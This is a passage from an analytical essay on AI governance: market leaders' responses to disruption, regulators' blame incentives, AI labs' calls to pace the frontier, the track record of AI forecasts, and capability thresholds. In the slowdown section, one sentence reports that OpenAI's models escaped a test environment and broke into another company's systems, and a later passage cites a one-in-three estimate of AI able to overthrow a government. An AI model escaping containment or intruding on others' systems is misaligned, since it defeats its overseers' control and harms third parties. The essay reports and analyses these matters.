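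Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, proposed a different test in Digitopoly's *Disrupting the Theory of Disruption*. He would drop the 24 cases in which leaders were not improving their products, because the theory was never about badly run firms, and he would ignore overshoot as a side issue. He would also require that leaders suffered a devastating blow, not just that they floundered, which would make the theory harder to confirm. Baatartogtokh replied that the original test was already very favourable to Christensen and Raynor, because they had picked all 77 cases themselves.

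Juan Pablo Vázquez Sampere of IE Business School also objected, in Vázquez Sampere, Bienenstock and Zuckerman's *Debating Disruptive Innovation*, that the theory has more than four elements and that 79 experts are not many for 77 industries. He counted more than 40 earlier articles that tested or challenged the theory. Christensen, McDonald and colleagues (2018), however, wrote in *Disruptive Innovation* that empirical research had rarely engaged with the theory's key parts.

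The complaint about experts is fair, since many of the verdicts must rest on one person's opinion. King and Baatartogtokh answer that a few random errors would not change the result. That is true, but people who have written the history of an industry may share a preference for complicated explanations, which would make their errors systematic. Even so, the replies mostly defend a narrower claim, that well-run market leaders sometimes fail because of the habits that made them successful. King and Baatartogtokh accept this claim, and would keep the theory as a warning against short-sightedness but stop using it to make predictions.

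Christensen's theory has a poor record of prediction even for disk drives. Christensen and a colleague, Joseph Bower, warned that manufacturers were neglecting 1.8-inch drives just as they had neglected earlier small formats. When Gary Marks, an executive at the drive maker Conner Peripherals, publicly disagreed, Christensen and Bower replied that he was making the mistake they had described. Marks was right, and by 2015 nobody made 1.8-inch drives and the larger formats dominated the industry.

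### Why famous failures can't give a failure rate

Suppose 1,000 market leaders each face a promising new technology, and 100 of them fail as a result. A book about 77 of those failures could describe every case accurately and still show a 100% failure rate, when the actual rate is 10%. Similarly, the 62% of leaders that floundered in King and Baatartogtokh's sample isn't an estimate of the general rate, because Christensen and Raynor chose the cases to illustrate disruption.

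The same problem affects explanations. Studying only failed firms can make listening closely to customers look dangerous, even if the firms that survived listened too. The disk-drive maker Seagate became a standard example of disruption because it overlooked the 3.5-inch drive and temporarily lost its lead. Yet an expert whom King and Baatartogtokh interviewed had found that Seagate and its competitors responded effectively to most such threats. Igami's data are better in this respect because they include every manufacturer recorded in the industry's yearbooks, whether or not it survived, but they come from an industry that attracted researchers because its leaders changed so often.

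A firm that fails to respond may also have made the right choice. King and Baatartogtokh's experts thought the leaders could not have responded in 30 of the 77 cases. Sony tried to keep its place as television moved from tubes to digital displays, and lost money that an earlier exit might have saved. Fujifilm survived the collapse of photographic film mainly by using its knowledge of chemicals to make coatings and cosmetics, and barely covered its costs in cameras. The head of one research programme on corporate strategy told the interviewers that, on average, "managers make the right choices".

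### Google before and after ChatGPT

Google had a capable chatbot model, LaMDA, before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, but kept it from the public. At a staff meeting that December, an employee asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Entrepreneur reported that Jeff Dean, who led Google's AI work, answered that the company had to act "more conservatively than a small startup" because of the risk to its reputation. Gizmodo made the same comparison in its account of the meeting. Google had more to lose than a start-up because a chatbot's errors could damage trust in the rest of the company.

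A chatbot could hurt Google's business as well as its reputation. When a chatbot condenses many websites into a paragraph, people have less reason to visit them, and Google was already feuding with news publishers. Search Engine Land, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that this was a concern too. Such a product might also reduce clicks on search ads, which brought in most of Google's money.

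Google already understood language models. Its executives may have underestimated how much the public would like a chatbot, but the reasons they gave for holding back were about what the company could lose. They gave those reasons to their own staff during an awkward week, so the account may be incomplete.

Google reacted quickly to ChatGPT, although disruption theory would predict paralysis. The chatbot reportedly set off a "code red" at the company, and on 6 February 2023, less than ten weeks after ChatGPT's release, Google announced a test version of its own chatbot, Bard. Fortune (2023) called it a response to a threat to Google's dominance in search. Two years later, Quartz reported that Google's Gemini models ranked among the best on Chatbot Arena, a site where users compare chatbots. By May 2026 Gemini had 900 million regular users, more than double the number a year earlier, according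 to *How Google is starting to win the AI race* (2026), a New York Times report carried in The Philadelphia Inquirer.

This fits the economists' account rather well. While no rival had a popular chatbot, Google had a lot to lose by releasing one. Once OpenAI released one, Google risked losing searches whether or not it had its own, so its main reason to wait disappeared. It also had the researchers, computers and customers to catch up. One company's experience isn't enough to establish a general rule, and a firm that hesitated as Google did but lacked its resources might not have recovered. But Google's caution about a technology it considered unreliable ended within weeks of a competitor's launch, which is a discouraging precedent for anyone who relies on AI companies to hold back voluntarily.

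### How blame tilts a regulator's choice

Regulators have no old product to protect. They do have reputations, and people don't blame them evenly for different kinds of mistake.

Suppose an official believes there is a 5% chance that a new technology will cause a loss of 100, and that a precaution costing 2 would prevent it. On average, the precaution prevents a loss of 5. There is a 95% chance that it will be a false alarm, meaning costly action against a danger that does not materialise, so the average cost of a false alarm is 1.9. That is well below 5, so acting is clearly worthwhile.

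Suppose the official personally bears 10% of the blame for a missed harm but 50% for a false alarm. The official's expected loss is then 0.5 from not acting and 0.95 from acting, so the official will do nothing, even with a perfect estimate of the risk.

These numbers are invented, but there are reasons to expect blame to fall this way. A missed harm may occur years later, when the official has changed jobs, and many other people will have missed it too. After a false alarm, everybody knows who ordered the precaution, and the companies that lost money will complain immediately. With these numbers, society should want the precaution whenever the chance of harm exceeds about 2%, but the official waits until it exceeds about 9%. If the risk is between those levels, better evidence about its size won't change what the official does.

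If the two shares of blame are swapped, the bias reverses. The official then acts on any risk above about 0.4%, including many for which the precaution does more harm than good. Drug approval can work like this. The precaution is to keep a drug off the market, and the harm is that patients go without the good it would have done.

In the early 1960s Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), refused to approve thalidomide, a sedative that caused severe birth defects in thousands of children in other countries. President Kennedy gave her a medal. A reviewer who approved a useful drug six months early probably wouldn't get one. Alexander Schmidt, who ran the FDA in the mid-1970s, complained that Congress had held countless hearings to criticise drug approvals, but that his staff couldn't find one about a failure to approve a drug. People injured by a drug usually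 know it, but those who die waiting for one rarely learn that it would have saved them. If the FDA wrongly keeps a safe drug off the market, nobody may ever discover the mistake.

Even in drug regulation, an agency can come to be blamed for not acting. In the late 1980s, people with AIDS knew which experimental drugs they were waiting for. They demonstrated outside the FDA's headquarters, and the agency widened access to unapproved treatments.

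An AI regulator's bias would therefore depend partly on the powers that lawmakers gave it. If its officials had to personally approve every frontier model before release, they might become as cautious as drug reviewers. In September 2026, Sarah Heck, Anthropic's head of public policy, called for a more limited system, with mandatory tests and a government power to block advanced models that prove unsafe, as reported by Berkowitz (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. Officials would have to confront a company to use that power. Unless the law also set a clear standard for when to block, they would probably still be biased towards doing nothing.

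### The derivatives warning of 1998

Sometimes an agency wants to act, and other parts of the government stop it. By the late 1990s, banks traded enormous quantities of derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a borrower defaults. These trades were made "over the counter", meaning privately and not on an exchange, and no US regulator could see who owed what to whom.

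Brooksley Born chaired the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, which oversees futures exchanges. In May 1998 the commission published a paper that asked whether the private market needed rules on matters such as disclosure and record-keeping, but proposed none. On the same day, Treasury Secretary Robert Rubin, Federal Reserve Chairman Alan Greenspan and Arthur Levitt, the head of the Securities and Exchange Commission, announced that they had "grave concerns" about the paper.

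They had a serious argument. US law generally prohibited trading futures outside an exchange. If Born's agency decided that some over-the-counter derivatives were really futures, a bank losing money on a contract might claim the contract was illegal and refuse to pay. Greenspan also believed that banks had every incentive to check on one another.

That September Long-Term Capital Management, a hedge fund with huge derivatives positions, nearly collapsed. The Federal Reserve Bank of New York arranged for fourteen financial firms to rescue it with $3.6 billion, partly because nobody knew how far its losses would spread. Born had warned about this kind of hidden exposure. A month later Congress temporarily barred her agency from writing new rules for the market. She left office in 1999, and in December 2000 the Commodity Futures Modernization Act exempted most over-the-counter derivatives from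 regulation by both her old agency and the Securities and Exchange Commission.

The face value of these contracts worldwide rose from about $95 trillion at the end of 2000 to $673 trillion in June 2008. The insurer AIG had sold a type called credit default swaps, which pay out when a borrower defaults, without setting aside money to cover the losses. The government had to commit more than $180 billion to save it. In 2011 the Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress had set up, concluded that over-the-counter derivatives had contributed significantly to the crisis and called the 2000 Act a key turning point. Four of its ten members dissented, including one who mainly blamed government housing policy.

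The responsible agency warned the government about the danger, and a dramatic example followed within four months. The government then removed the agency's power to act. Born did not predict the crisis of 2008, however. Credit default swaps were still a small market in 1998, and rules based on her paper might not have restrained AIG.

It is harder to say whether the officials who overruled Born saw the danger. Greenspan told Congress in October 2008 that he had been partly wrong to oppose regulating credit default swaps, which suggests that he had underestimated the risk. But the banks' interests still mattered. They profited from the trade every year, while taxpayers later covered much of the loss, so Greenspan's mistake had powerful supporters that Born's warning lacked. More expertise at her agency would not have changed this. The government institutes that now test AI models are in an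 even weaker position than her agency was, because most have no regulatory powers.

### Why AI developers ask to slow down together

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). They feared AI systems would begin to design their own successors faster than anybody could understand or control them. A week earlier OpenAI had disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into another company's systems.

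The statement asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for a slowdown, but it did not ask any company to slow down. The reason was that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow", as quoted by the commentator Zvi in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the labs' situation to a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two companies would each gain 3 if both slowed down, and 1 if both raced. If only one slows down, it gets 0 and its rival gets 4. Each does better by racing, whatever the other does, because it gets 4 instead of 3 if its rival slows down, and 1 instead of 0 if its rival races. So both race and get 1 instead of 3, even if they agree completely about the danger.

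Outside pressure for an agreement grew in September. In a letter on the New York State Assembly website (2026), the lawmakers behind three state AI safety laws urged the companies to immediately set up a joint framework for pacing. On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) proposed slowing the rate at which models improve. Elon Musk, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis endorsed the idea within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026).

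Anthropic committed itself to only the first of the three steps in Amodei's plan, giving outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. The other two steps cover limits on the speed of progress, and they depend on other companies and on governments. Amodei wrote that coordination would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Some forms of coordination would need government support for legal reasons, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. Amodei would also limit any slowdown among democracies to the size of their lead over China.

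Taken at face value, these statements show that some of the people who run AI companies see a serious risk and believe they would lose too much by dealing with it alone. But an executive who wanted favourable publicity, or rules that would burden smaller competitors, might make the same statements. The investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to concentrate power in Anthropic. *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* (Albergotti, 2026) suggested that a costly race for the biggest model may not be the best sales pitch. David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He wrote that if they didn't, it would prove that this was "just another bid for regulatory capture".

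Sacks's challenge is a reasonable test, though a company caught in a real prisoner's dilemma would fail it too. Anthropic has partly passed it. In November, Amodei disclosed that the company had delayed its next model's pretraining, the first and usually longest stage of training, by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that the main aims were to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the delay. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it in research on improving later models. OpenAI had said in August that it would slow development of its Astra model because of cybersecurity concerns.

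Outsiders can't easily check when Anthropic would otherwise have started training, and the news came in an essay that also outlined legislation, less than two weeks after the company's stock-market debut. Still, under the simple dilemma, no company would slow down at all. Real companies can give up part of a lead without losing all of it, and they may gain something in return. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) argues that good safety practices attract recruits, and that rivals copy those practices once they hear why candidates turned them down. Amodei is an interested party, but he describes a real way competition could reward caution.

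A company acting alone probably has little room for caution. If time horizons keep doubling every 3.6 months, a developer that waits six weeks gives up an increase of about 30% in the length of tasks its models can complete. Amodei called the delay very substantial, given that the leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In September he had written that slowing down could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if it provided an extra year or two.

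## How forecasts of AI have erred, in both directions

An extra year for safety work matters much more if dangerous AI systems are two years away than if they are thirty years away. Any company or government that decides how cautious to be is therefore relying on a forecast, even if nobody has written it down. Since about 2021, most forecasters have expected AI to improve more slowly than it has. The best-known earlier mistakes were predictions that AI would improve faster than it did.

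### Predictions that came true late, or not at all

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted that a computer would be the world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. In 1965 Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do, which they still can't.

Some later predictions were more accurate about the technology but wrong about its effects. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. AI programs have since become very good at finding particular abnormalities in scans. Yet in 2025 American hospitals offered a record number of training places in diagnostic radiology, about 1,200. Reading images is only part of a radiologist's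 job, and hospitals and insurers have mostly wanted a doctor to take responsibility for the result. Hinton later said that he had been talking only about image analysis, and that he was wrong about the timing but not the direction.

Also in 2016, John Zimmer, the president of the ride-hailing company Lyft, predicted that self-driving cars would provide most of its rides within five years. At the end of 2024 they provided 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips, according to *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, from the Forecasting Research Institute. Fortune reported in November 2026 that Waymo, the market leader, was giving more than half a million rides a week, about three times as many as at the end of 2024, so the share is probably still around 1%. In 2025 the median forecast among AI experts for 2027 was 7.3%, which now looks much too high. Dan Mayland,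 a professional forecaster, predicted 2.2% because he expected companies to expand slowly, city by city and regulator by regulator.

Famous predictions are a poor sample of forecasts. *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), an unsigned scorecard, marks four of five settled predictions as missed, but its editors deliberately chose the most prominent ones. A list of hits and misses also treats a forecast that is six months late like one that is thirty years late. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, looked at how late AI company leaders' predictions were and concluded that anyone who had read their "six months" as six to 18 months would have done pretty well.

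Less famous forecasts have a better record. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* looked back six years later at a survey in which 352 AI scientists predicted dates for 32 milestones, and judged the predictions about right overall. The State of AI Report, an annual industry review, has graded 59 of its own predictions from 2018 to 2024, counting 31 as right, 8 as partly right and 20 as wrong. Most of these predictions were about unlikely events, and the report's publishers point out that predicting nothing unusual would score well without informing readers.

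### What the 2022 tournament can show

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, in which 169 people forecast threats to humanity such as pandemics, nuclear war and AI. Some were experts in these subjects. Others were superforecasters, people who had proved unusually accurate in earlier contests. By September 2025, 38 of the 172 questions had known outcomes. Four were about AI's abilities, and the institute reported in *What did forecasters get right and wrong* (Forecasting Research Institute) how likely each group had thought the results that actually occurred:

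| What AI achieved | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| The score reached on MATH, a set of competition problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| The score reached on MMLU, exam questions in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| The score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

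A low probability is not by itself an error. If a forecaster gives 2.3% to each of 100 unrelated events, about two of them should happen, and if none did, the forecasts would probably have been too high. A 2.3% risk can also be high enough to justify preparing. In the earlier example of an official and a cheap precaution, acting was worthwhile for society at any risk above 2%.

The four surprising outcomes were related, because all of them depended on whether language models would improve quickly. If they had been unrelated, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500. At the other extreme, the Olympiad gold could happen only if the other three did. The chance of all four would then equal the chance of the gold alone, which superforecasters put at 2.3% and experts at 8.6%. The right figures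 are somewhere between these extremes, probably nearer the second. The results therefore favour the experts, but they are closer to one surprise than to four.

Another contest had a similar result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reviews forecasts of benchmark scores that the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt collected between 2021 and 2023. AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and superforecasters from the company Hypermind were the furthest off. The crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, did better. Both contests included the MATH benchmark, however, so their results partly reflect the same unexpected progress.

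Superforecasters and experts in the 2022 tournament were both far too optimistic about climate technology, so the results don't support the idea that forecasters underestimate new technology in general. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured about 10,000 tonnes that year, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes and the experts' was 600,000.

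The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in hydrogen, carbon capture and AI. Perhaps specialists tend to expect fast progress in whatever they work on, and in AI this happened to make their forecasts more accurate. Across all the resolved questions, the two groups were almost equally accurate.

Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and another that extends the current trend. These rules did well partly because many questions were about slow-moving quantities or rare events that did not occur. Taking the median of people's forecasts improved accuracy substantially, but there was no evidence that even the medians beat the rule that extends the trend.

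Accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with how dangerous people thought AI, or anything else, would be by 2100, so governments can't use these scores to decide whom to trust about the risk of a catastrophe this century.

### One year ahead

People who follow AI closely can do much better over a shorter period. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered a survey by AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Most had some experience in the field, usually five years or less. They were unusually bullish, and half expected that by 2030 machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people. The research group Epoch AI helped to analyse how their forecasts for the end of 2025 turned out:

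| Question | Starting figure | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, extremely hard mathematics | 2%, later 24% | 40% | 40.7% |
| RE-Bench, machine-learning research, where 1 is a human expert's level | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified, repairs to real software | 55%, later 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, simple computer tasks | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, hacking competitions | 35% | 62% | 82% |
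| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's biggest problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

The later starting figures come from o3, an OpenAI model whose results appeared around the time of the survey.

Some respondents underestimated Cybench scores because they focused on how hard the test was and ignored how fast scores were rising. Others expected companies to withhold good results, since a model skilled at hacking attracts scrutiny. On SWE-bench, respondents noticed that scores usually climb quickly once they start to rise, and their forecasts were slightly too high.

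The revenue forecast was the worst of the near-term misses, and about 40% of the shortfall came from an outdated baseline. The survey's baseline of $4.7 billion relied on OpenAI's revenue from August 2024, but by December the true total was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast implied 3.4-fold growth, which would have given almost $22 billion from the correct baseline. The rest of the shortfall arose because revenue grew about 4.8-fold in a single year.

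Even people who expected AI to transform the world soon underestimated how much customers would pay for it. *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario known for its very fast timeline, projected that the leading AI company would be earning $38 billion a year by September 2026. According to Todd, Anthropic was actually earning about $65 billion. But Todd and most other forecasters were right that AI would not have large effects on employment or economic output by then.

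Practical effects are hard to predict from test scores, and forecasters have erred in both directions. A researcher at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, found in an earlier study of Metaculus forecasts that people had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated computing power, numbers of publications and, to a lesser extent, economic measures. Forecasters also have years of benchmark results to extrapolate from, but much less data on how people use AI.

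For oversight, the most worrying miss in the AI Digest survey may be about weapons. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the risk from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons from "medium" to "high" during 2025, and OpenAI did raise it. Many respondents doubted, probably correctly, that a model could invent a truly new threat. But OpenAI's definition also covered helping people with only basic training to create a known kind of threat, which respondents underestimated.

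### The panel that progress kept overtaking

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys 339 experts from industry, universities and other organisations every month for their AI forecasts. About 60 superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025).

In spring 2026, LEAP asked about time horizons at 80% reliability instead of the usual 50%. The longest time horizon was then 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute) reports that the median expert predicted 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

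The experts seem to have assumed exponential growth. If 1.5 hours doubles every seven months, the pace METR reported in 2025, it becomes 3.4 hours by the end of December. If it doubles every 3.6 months, the pace METR reported in November 2026, it becomes 7.5 hours. The experts may have used the right kind of curve with an old growth rate, although the match with the seven-month pace could be a coincidence.

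Todd, who is on the panel, made a similar mistake in his forecasts. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low benchmark scores. When a model's score rises from 2% to 4%, it has doubled, so an equal amount of progress would take it to 8%, not the 6% that most people would naturally guess. In August 2025 Todd predicted that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. It reached 40% by the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. Scores cannot keep doubling as they approach 100%, and the SWE-bench forecasters overshot in that range.

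Some of LEAP's forecasting failures are less dramatic than they look. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, to reach 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, years ahead of the forecast. But a reader who commented on the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* pointed out that the set had just 15 problems. The previous best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 solved five, including only two that none of the earlier models had solved.

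LEAP's members also forecast when AI would surpass them at forecasting. In a report published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' score on the ForecastBench benchmark by 2028, while experts expected this by 2030 and the public by 2033. In November, the writer Scott Alexander reported in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (2026) that AI systems already equalled or beat top humans on traditional questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) found that ten Metaculus professionals were still ahead of the ten best AI systems, but by a margin that could easily be due to chance.

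Parity therefore came more than a year before even the superforecasters' median forecast of when they would be beaten. Many of them had doubted that the milestone would mean much. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes their objections, including that many questions concern weather, sport and share prices, where quick access to data helps more than judgement. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in playing down the milestone, but the objections it quotes come from LEAP's own report.

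### Base rates and the Millennium Prize

Superforecasters usually begin with a base rate, meaning how often similar things have happened before. This works well as long as the causes stay much the same, but it can fail badly if a new cause becomes important.

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for the solution of each of seven famous problems. In summer 2025, LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) asked 277 experts and 58 superforecasters how likely AI was to solve one, or substantially help to, by 2030. The median answer in both groups was about 20%. AI researchers had been even more doubtful in a December 2024 survey, giving a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind.

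Mayland told the Forecasting Research Institute that he started from a very low base rate, since the problems were around a hundred years old on average and mathematicians had solved only one of the seven. He then considered a remark by Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, in early 2025, that his company might be a year and a half away from a solution. Mayland had to decide how much to trust an executive with a commercial interest in the claim. He settled on a 40% chance by 2030, twice the panel's median.

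In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of the problems, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Hassabis had been nearly right about the timing, though a different company produced the solution. The low base rate reflected how quickly human mathematicians solve such problems, so it was poor evidence about AI.

Mayland also gave a forecast of 2% for 2027, which will almost certainly prove correct. The Clay Institute does not recognise a solution until at least two years after publication, so only a solution published before the end of 2025 could have counted. His forecast accurately reflected the institute's procedures, but an official who took it as an estimate of what AI could do would have been badly misled.

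LEAP's question about government action had a similar limitation. In a survey that ended on 10 June 2026, experts gave a 50% chance that America, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. Two days later the US government ordered that foreigners' access to two Anthropic models be suspended. According to *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Forecasting Research Institute), the order did not count because the models had already been released.

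### Who changed their minds in 2026

In November 2026 several prominent forecasters brought their predicted dates forward within days of one another, mainly because of METR's study of research at Anthropic. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's internal models had been improving 1.9 times as fast as before on a combined index of tests, or between 1.1 and 2.9 times under other assumptions. It guessed that by October 2026 AI accounted for about 80% of the extra speed, but warned that this figure was very uncertain. These figures appear in *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网.

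Five days after METR published, the AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, predicted that AI would probably surpass human AI researchers in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down. Less than three months earlier, Daniel Kokotajlo, the most bullish member of the team, had given only a 50% chance of this before 2029. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel changed his forecast more. He wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away. He now expects AI to match the best human experts in every field by 2030, and possibly in 2027.

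Paul Christiano once led AI safety at a US government institute and recently joined OpenAI's board. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he said there is a one in three chance of AI powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year if nobody slows down.

This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, for the same reason as the four tournament questions. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people revising their forecasts in response to METR's report, so if the report is misleading, they will all be wrong together.

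The economist Karthik Tadepalli largely endorsed METR's findings but soon decided that people were overreacting. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027* (Tadepalli, 2026), he argues that the study covers only the automation of AI research. An AI that excels at this might still need data from other fields to outperform experts in them, and that data could be slow to collect. He also thinks that Anthropic's faster progress is probably partly due to more computing power for experiments. Patel accepts part of the sceptics' case. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), he says it is "totally wrong" to expect a system like GPT-6 to automate all office work, because current models lack basic abilities to learn on the job.

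Most experts on LEAP still expect a much longer wait. In spring 2026, before METR's study, the median expert gave an 80% chance that artificial general intelligence (AGI) would exist before 2100 and, if it did, a median date of 2050. LEAP defined AGI as a system that outperforms most professionals at nearly all non-physical work at a reasonable cost. Strictly, the experts were predicting when most of the panel would agree that AGI existed, which might be later than its actual arrival. Such details are easy to misreport. According to a comment on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an earlier report after readers noticed that it presented a predicted share of panellists, 23%, as a probability.

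Experts' forecast dates have also changed a lot before. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 2,778 researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. A similar survey a year earlier had put the date at 2060. If forecasts shift that much again, a plan that depends on the current median could soon be out of date.

Late in November Kokotajlo debated Ege Erdil, a researcher who has long expected slower change. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, but he gives about a 20% chance that AI will trigger a burst of progress and surpass every human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo puts the chance above 50%. Patel's summary in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) reports that they agreed this is not a huge difference, and that society needs a serious plan at either probability.

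## When tests and thresholds fail to show a jump

A company that can't predict when AI will become dangerous can instead test each new model and tighten its safeguards when the results warrant it. The leading developers all have rules for doing this. These rules depend on tests detecting a dangerous change when it comes, but some tests detect it late or not at all, even when competent, honest people run them.

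### How steady progress can look sudden

Suppose a task takes 20 steps and one mistake ruins it. If a model gets each step right with probability p, and the steps don't affect one another, its chance of completing the task is p to the power 20.

| Chance of getting each step right | Chance of completing the task | Chance of completing it at least once in ten tries |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.2% | 11% |
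| 90% | 12% | 73% |
| 95% | 36% | 99% |
| 99% | 82% | almost 100% |

An evaluator who scored individual steps would see slow improvement, from 80% to 99%, while one who scored whole tasks would see the model go from almost useless to fairly dependable. The second evaluator would also miss the early progress. At 80% per step, a model would more likely than not fail every task in a test of 50 such tasks, and so would look no better than a model at 50% per step.

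Both scores are correct, and which one to watch depends on the harm. A student can learn a lot from a tutor who is right 95% of the time, but someone breaking into a bank's network through 20 layers of defence gains nothing from getting through 19. If the bank doesn't notice failed attempts, the last column matters most. When the model's reliability at each step rises from 80% to 90%, an intruder's chance of getting in within ten tries rises from 11% to 73%. The danger increases suddenly, as when aeroplanes took the Atlantic record, although the underlying skill improves gradually.

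The table simplifies real tasks. Models can notice and repair some of their mistakes, which makes long tasks easier than the table implies. But retrying doesn't help a model that lacks a necessary skill, as with the tasks that GPT-5 failed every time.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

In the early 2020s researchers argued about whether language models really acquired abilities suddenly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lacked it and larger ones had it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. In arithmetic, one of the paper's examples, GPT-3's performance stayed near zero as the model grew, until the version with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network) did much better.

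*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) replied that the scoring had created many of these jumps. An answer to a sum earned credit only if every digit was correct, as in the 20-step problem but with fewer steps. When the researchers counted how many digits were wrong instead, the same family of models improved smoothly. A larger set of questions also showed that small models were already doing better than chance. Over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave partial credit. The researchers also produced "emergent" abilities in image-recognition networks by scoring them harshly.

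Wei and colleagues acknowledged in 2022 that all-or-nothing scores could hide gradual gains. Wei later added that getting most of the digits right isn't enough for someone who asks for a sum.

Later work gave each side some support. Du and colleagues (2024) found in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* that on some tasks models performed at chance until their general skill at predicting text passed a certain level, even when they were scored on a continuous scale. Snell and colleagues (2024) showed in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* that giving small models extra training on a task could reveal an ability before it appeared without that training. In the best cases, this gave advance warning of abilities in models trained with up to four times as much computation.

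A finer score can therefore warn only someone who has already thought of the ability and worked out its steps. Schaeffer and colleagues drew their smooth curves for abilities that were already well known, but an evaluator in 2026 has to guess which ability will matter next.

### How a capability threshold works

A developer that sets a capability threshold starts with a harm, such as a beginner using a model to make a biological weapon. It can't test for that directly, so it chooses a proxy, perhaps a set of questions about why laboratory experiments go wrong. If the model's result on the proxy reaches a level set beforehand, the developer applies stronger safeguards, such as filters that block dangerous requests or tighter security around the model. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google's "critical capability levels" are versions of this system.

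The company decides what would worry it before it has a finished model to sell, which is the main attraction of this approach. But a mistake at any of the four steps can leave a dangerous model without the intended safeguards.

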